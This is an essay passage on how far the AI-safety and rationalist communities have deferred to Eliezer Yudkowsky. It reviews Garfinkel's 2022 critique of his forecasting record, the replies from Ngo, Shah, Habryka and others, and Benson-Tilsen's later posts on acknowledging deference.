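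Yudkowsky defended admiration on 22 March 2009, the day Shulman published his warning. In *You're Calling Who A Cult Leader?*, he wrote that he had worried about being a cult leader until he saw people accuse Paul Graham of being one. Graham was an essayist and investor who ran Hacker News, an online forum, and Y Combinator, a fund for start-up companies. His critics had compared the long hours of start-up founders to the sleep deprivation that cults use. Yudkowsky found this absurd and concluded that nonconformists are wrongly suspicious of any strong admiration. He called Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the most awesome book he had ever read, and saw no need to balance the praise by listing his disagreements with Hofstadter.

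Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a scene in a library. A teenager asks a writer to recommend a book and takes it off the shelf, and the people nearby gasp that he is going to read it just because somebody told him to. Yudkowsky rightly sides with the teenager, who risks a few hours and can judge the advice for himself once he has read the book.

Yudkowsky's defense of enthusiasm for work that deserves it does not contradict Shulman, who objected to reverence. A person can love *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and still examine Hofstadter's next claim as carefully as anyone else's. Shulman and Yudkowsky differ more over how worried Yudkowsky's own readers should be. Yudkowsky suspected that the accusations against him had the same cause as those against Graham, but he had just noted that Graham, unlike him, did not ask readers for donations and was not trying to build advanced AI or save the world.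 Readers therefore had more to lose by overrating Yudkowsky than by overrating Graham.

Two commenters better explained why some readers were uneasy. One thought they might not mind admiring somebody hugely, but might balk at learning nearly their whole way of evaluating ideas from one person without independent evidence that the person was trustworthy. Another noticed that many of the beliefs that inclined them to accept Yudkowsky's next idea had also come from him. Such a reader might find each new post convincing and count it as a further success, even though they are judging it partly by standards they got from Yudkowsky.

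A third commenter agreed with Yudkowsky "about nearly everything" and felt a need to diversify, as if their opinions were all eggs in one basket. They had read about half the books he recommended, wondered whether this made them a follower, and decided to keep following his recommendations until they stopped being good. They still worried about sharing so many of his opinions. The commenter considered most people they had seen adopt all of a charismatic leader's beliefs to be sheep, and assumed that those people also thought they had reasoned their way there. The commenter knew of no solution "except the hard way".

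A reader who agrees with an author about everything has reason to worry. An author who is right about 90 per cent of fifty disputed questions is wrong about five of them, and a reader who agrees with all fifty answers makes the same five mistakes. But diversifying is the wrong remedy, because replacing a well-supported belief with a worse one only makes the reader less accurate.

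## Has AI safety deferred too much to Yudkowsky?

In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong that became known as "Death with Dignity". He wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and that people should still do whatever most improved humanity's slim odds of survival. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded that June on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) mostly set aside Yudkowsky's arguments and asked how much Yudkowsky's belief in them should sway other people.

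Deferring to someone means adopting a belief because they hold it, without assessing the reasons for it. Garfinkel thought it sensible for newcomers to defer to some extent. But he argued that they should defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk from AI no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He feared that if people adopted Yudkowsky's near-certainty and it was wrong, they would neglect other dangers, become needlessly anxious and make the movement look like a cult.

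Garfinkel saw evidence of deference in the stir caused by the essay, which he said contained no significant new arguments. An employee of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, answered that the essay followed hundreds of thousands of words of argument, many of them in conversations published in late 2021. Another commenter asked how many people had read those conversations, which were very long and had no summaries. One newcomer had assumed that few people challenged Yudkowsky because they felt "reverence and fealty" to him for getting the field started. These are anecdotes, and nobody in the discussion measured how common deference was.

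Trust can also affect what people read without determining what they believe. One commenter had studied Yudkowsky's next essay carefully, mostly because of his track record and writing ability, and said they would probably have skipped it if a stranger had written it. Garfinkel didn't object to this, because he thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading.

### Three old predictions

Garfinkel's oldest example dates from the 1990s, when Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of building things atom by atom would arrive by 2010, and thought it virtually certain that people would misuse it. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. The institute at first aimed to build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology could destroy the world.

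Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared this to digging up a high-school essay. He thought Yudkowsky had first written the passage at about 17, and admitted that he himself had once believed any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Garfinkel replied that teenagers seldom start an organization and spend years on such a belief, and that this belief closely resembled what Yudkowsky was now saying about AI. The MIRI employee said that Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, had been predicting 2015. Yudkowsky may therefore have gone wrong partly by deferring to Drexler, though the employee did not think that excused him.

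One commenter doubted that a failed prediction of extinction should count against anyone, because nobody would have been alive to give Yudkowsky credit if he had been right. But if a friend insists that a device across the room has an even chance of exploding every minute, and twelve hours pass without an explosion, the people in the room have excellent reason to think the friend was wrong. The commenter accepted this but still found it odd to penalize someone for a prediction that could never have earned them credit.

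Garfinkel's next example was a 2001 forecast that Yudkowsky's small team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Habryka noted that it was presented only as a guess. The MIRI employee called it very dumb to expect the institute's first untested idea to work. In 2023 a commenter defended Yudkowsky's dates, though not his team's prospects, pointing out that in 1999 he had named 2020 as the most realistic estimate for AI that improves itself to superhuman level, when almost everybody else would have dismissed the idea. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build it, so his estimate looks better than it did when Garfinkel wrote. But his team did not succeed, and Garfinkel knew of nothing significant that anyone had built on its designs.

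The most relevant example is the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, because Yudkowsky was no longer a teenager and the subject was AI. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power writing a program in a basement. The program would rewrite itself and soon become powerful enough to transform the world. Garfinkel said Yudkowsky had found it plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. But in a footnote, Garfinkel quoted Yudkowsky's reply that this didn't sound right except for the last stretch, after the AI had nanotechnology.

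Hanson had put more weight on computing power and data, which turned out to be central to progress. But he also praised Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which Garfinkel called a dead end. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, thought Yudkowsky's side of the debate had held up well because modern AI consists of simple, general programs that take over one field after another, while Hanson had expected many specialized ones. The MIRI employee also preferred Yudkowsky's side, but conceded that Yudkowsky had underestimated how much computing power AI would need and had failed to predict the success of deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

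Since 2022, it has looked less and less likely that a small team in a basement will build powerful AI. The strongest systems come from large companies that spend enormous sums on computing, and no single insight has let a small team leap ahead of them. But AI now helps to develop AI, as Yudkowsky expected, and this could still speed up progress sharply. The record so far is evidence against his account of who would build powerful AI and with what resources, and weaker evidence about how fast progress will be from here.

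### How much can a list of mistakes prove?

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists a few years earlier, formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record, and used the first examples that came to mind. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes.

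One commenter imagined hiring an investigator to find every bad thing done by Alice, whom everyone considers extremely moral. The investigator will find something, but if it is less than people expected, they should think better of Alice. Similarly, Garfinkel's list should lower a reader's opinion of Yudkowsky only if it is worse than what a similar search would find on other people who have made bold forecasts for twenty years. Nobody had done that search. The list is more useful to a reader who believed that Yudkowsky was hardly ever wrong, since a few clear mistakes are enough to refute that.

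Habryka also objected that Yudkowsky had disowned his early writings. Someone who learns from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, so the disavowal affects how far to trust Yudkowsky's next forecast. But as far as Garfinkel could tell, Yudkowsky's regret was that he had taken so long to see that AI was dangerous. Garfinkel had found nothing in which Yudkowsky considered what his failed prediction of doom by nanotechnology should teach him about predicting doom by AI.

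Commenters added an example from quantum mechanics that did not depend on how a forecast turned out. In 2008 Yudkowsky had called the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, "an obvious fact" to anyone who reasons properly. A physicist in the discussion agreed with him and argued that if many-worlds is true, the people who were most confident deserve the most credit. Another commenter replied that someone who is 99.9999999 per cent sure a coin will land heads is a terrible reasoner even if it does. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who broadly shared Yudkowsky's view of the physics, still thought he was wrong to compare many-worlds to the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun, because many-worlds might be false if physicists were deeply mistaken about the laws of nature, while the Earth would still go round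 the Sun.

Garfinkel eventually conceded that his main claim was "importantly under-supported". He had set out Yudkowsky's mistakes but barely weighed them against the reasons to trust him. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments.

### Originality against calibration

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, put much more weight on those reasons. He called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false" and described Yudkowsky as one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. He argued that most people with cleaner records had never made a big claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was poorly calibrated, meaning that he was right less often than his confidence implied. But he thought people mainly need to defer when deciding which ideas to take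 seriously, and that originality matters more for that purpose than exact probabilities.

Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but denied that this made his estimates unusually reliable. The first person to take an idea seriously may have been early because they were too confident, and may since have grown attached to the idea. Garfinkel added that the movement already took AI risk seriously, so it now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was closer to 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

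Ngo replied that the exact figure seldom changes what people should do. He took the example of an organization set up to fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could work more. Its value, Ngo said, depends mainly on whether the key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky puts that at 90 per cent and everyone else at 10. A funder who ignores Yudkowsky uses 0.1. A funder who halves his figure to allow for overconfidence, and gives the result 30 per cent of the weight, gets

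0.3 × (0.5 × 0.9) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organization then looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference beside the other uncertainties in funding AI safety.

Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, thought this method hid the disagreements that matter most. If Yudkowsky is 99.99 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone, then by his estimate preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000, and the work loses nearly all its value. Shah put the risk from AI below 50 per cent, which cuts the value by less than half. He had heard the 99.99 per cent figure second-hand, and another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, the work would be worth a tenth of what it is worth at 50 per cent.

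The two calculations differ mostly because Ngo's funder defers partly and Shah's defers completely. The table applies Ngo's kind of averaging to Shah's example. It combines Yudkowsky's 0.01 per cent chance of surviving AI with everyone else's 50 per cent, and assumes that the value of preventing a pandemic is proportional to the combined chance.

| Weight given to Yudkowsky | Estimated chance of surviving AI | Value of preventing pandemics, compared with not deferring |
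|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 35% | 70% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.02% |

Ngo said that a funder who gives Yudkowsky 30 per cent of the weight should hardly change course. The effect is enormous only when someone adopts his figure almost unchanged. Garfinkel was most worried about people new to the field, who have the fewest other views to average with Yudkowsky's.

Ngo also thought it was a mistake to defer to an expert one question at a time. Yudkowsky rated the danger from AI very high, but Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky also thought extra money would do little to reduce it. A funder who deferred to him only about the danger might move money from pandemics to AI, even though his views together wouldn't clearly support that. Shah doubted this, because he could think of costly projects Yudkowsky would favor, such as paying key people millions of dollars to spend a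 week on Yudkowsky's arguments.

They came closer to agreeing on a different procedure, in which a funder chooses several experts, gives each a weight, and divides the money among the plans they recommend. Shah pointed out that lowering one expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would then move a fifth of the budget. Ngo expected a smaller effect, since each expert's side could give up influence over questions it cared little about. Either way, Yudkowsky's past mistakes are relevant to how much weight the funder should give him.

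### Who deserves the credit?

Ngo's argument depends on whether Yudkowsky originated the important ideas. Gwern Branwen credited him with creating AI safety as a field, and described Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as Yudkowsky's work with an Oxford logo added. A commenter then cited a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Bostrom answered that such a system could be highly intelligent and have no motivation to act morally. Bostrom's answer became one of the basic ideas of the field, and in this exchange he was explaining it to Yudkowsky. Another commenter noted that Bostrom had also borrowed from Yudkowsky, since a chapter of his book uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson.

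Habryka also credited Yudkowsky, more than anyone else, with the movement's habit of making bets and numerical forecasts. A commenter replied that Hanson had written about betting on scientific theories in 1990 and on prediction markets in 1996, and that Philip Tetlock had published his study of expert forecasts in 2005, all before the Sequences began. Habryka accepted that much of this culture would have appeared without Yudkowsky, but still thought him the person most responsible for it. Garfinkel said he had met most of the ideas people associate with Yudkowsky in college courses and popular books, and that Shulman had made a similar point. Shulman had warned thirteen years earlier that readers would credit Yudkowsky with other people's discoveries, and well-informed admirers still needed reminding of his predecessors.

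Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had probably done a great deal of good by persuading people to work on AI risk, but that this was no reason to trust his estimates. He imagined that Yudkowsky had never published anything and that a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into people's heads. Yudkowsky would then have had no influence, but his beliefs would have been just as accurate. One commenter objected that by choosing to publish on this subject, Yudkowsky had shown good judgement about what was important. That is a fair reason to take his choice of subjects seriously, but it is little evidence about whether the risk is 5 per cent or 99 per cent.

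The August 2023 post *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* made the broader charge that admiring Yudkowsky teaches readers to distrust real experts. If so, the harm goes beyond his own mistakes, because his readers will also ignore the people best placed to correct those mistakes. The post scored 47 points on the EA Forum but minus 32 on LessWrong.

### Admitting to deference

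In *The problem of graceful deference*, former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025) calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can. He still believes that deferring to Yudkowsky did damage. He thinks the field put too much into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. He describes this as a correlated failure, in which many people made the same mistake because they took their views from Yudkowsky and shared his blind spots.

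He includes himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he explained how it might help researchers understand and control an AI's goals. He now wishes he had said he did it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. The explanation he gave was also true, but it made him sound like an independent supporter of the research plan.

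In an information cascade, people copy one another's conclusions, so one judgement can look like many. Suppose a newcomer starts with even odds that AGI will arrive within ten years, and should double those odds for each independent expert who expects it. Five independent experts would raise the probability to 97 per cent. If four of the five were repeating the other, it should rise only to 67 per cent. Benson-Tilsen suspects that something like this has happened with AGI forecasts, and that the apparent consensus on less than a decade is partly unreal. He wants people to say whose forecast they are relying on, so that he can criticize that person's reasons instead of an "amorphous unaccountable ooze".

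In a follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), he suggests ways to do this. People should say where they got an idea, and distinguish what they have observed or worked out themselves from what they are passing on. If they change a probability after hearing other people's views, they should report the original figure too. They can decline to debate a claim they haven't investigated and send the critic to the person they trust, as long as they say what would make them stop trusting that person.

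The argument over Garfinkel's post had already shown that naming a source, rather than citing unnamed experts, can help because the source can correct mistakes. Habryka supported his view of the Hanson debate by saying that Christiano, too, thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano explained that he had meant Hanson's predictions of when AI would arrive. He thought Hanson had done better than Yudkowsky on whether progress would be gradual and spread across many groups. Habryka then corrected his comment.

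Benson-Tilsen says that people could have avoided the correlated failure just by saying that they were deferring, but a hundred researchers who openly follow one person will still make that person's mistakes unless somebody checks the original claim. His earlier list, *Dangers of deference* (2022), identifies another problem that admitting deference doesn't fix. Someone who copies an opinion doesn't have the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't apply it well or revise it correctly when new evidence comes in.

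Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, questioned why people had deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. In the comments under *The problem of graceful deference*, he wrote that Yudkowsky had tried to win by technical means without worrying enough that this would inspire others to do the same. Yudkowsky had also believed that a small team could win the race to build AI while also doing the extra work of making it safe, and had expected much faster progress on hard problems such as decision theory. Dai said these mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them in public. He, too, chose his examples, and a fair test of his foresight would include any of his warnings that proved wrong. But if he remembers his old posts correctly, other people could have weighed his objections back then.

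Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions and that people mistakenly trusted him to choose the strategy. He asked whether a halo effect, Yudkowsky's confident writing, or something else had hidden the errors. Benson-Tilsen thought that explaining the background well was strong evidence of being good at strategy. He also said each of Dai's questions could take a career to master, and no newcomer had time for that. One reason he gave for deference was the wish to stay in step with one's group. He denied that working for Yudkowsky's institute had swayed him and said he considered being paid an added obligation to think for himself.

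These explanations don't require a halo effect. A new researcher who knows little, wants to fit in and has one obvious authority to follow would probably defer even without admiring that authority's other qualities. To show a halo effect, someone would have to find that people who admired Yudkowsky's explanations rated his strategy more highly than equally informed people who didn't. Dai offered no such comparison.

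Dai had taken the praise of Yudkowsky as a defense of deferring to him, though Benson-Tilsen repeatedly denied that it was one. Benson-Tilsen banned Dai from commenting on his posts, citing "grossly negligent reading comprehension", a description he later withdrew. Dai admitted that he had partly misunderstood, but pointed out that the post had said people didn't have to stop deferring.

Dai also blamed Yudkowsky for "not explicitly pushing back on the over-deference", whereas Garfinkel, in his first footnote, credited him with often warning against it. Garfinkel has the better evidence. Besides writing *The Litany Against Gurus*, Yudkowsky said in his June 2022 essay on why he expected disaster that the field needed people who could have written the essay without prompting. But a new researcher in 2016 would not have known from general advice to think for oneself that the plan to win by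 technical work was one of the things to doubt.
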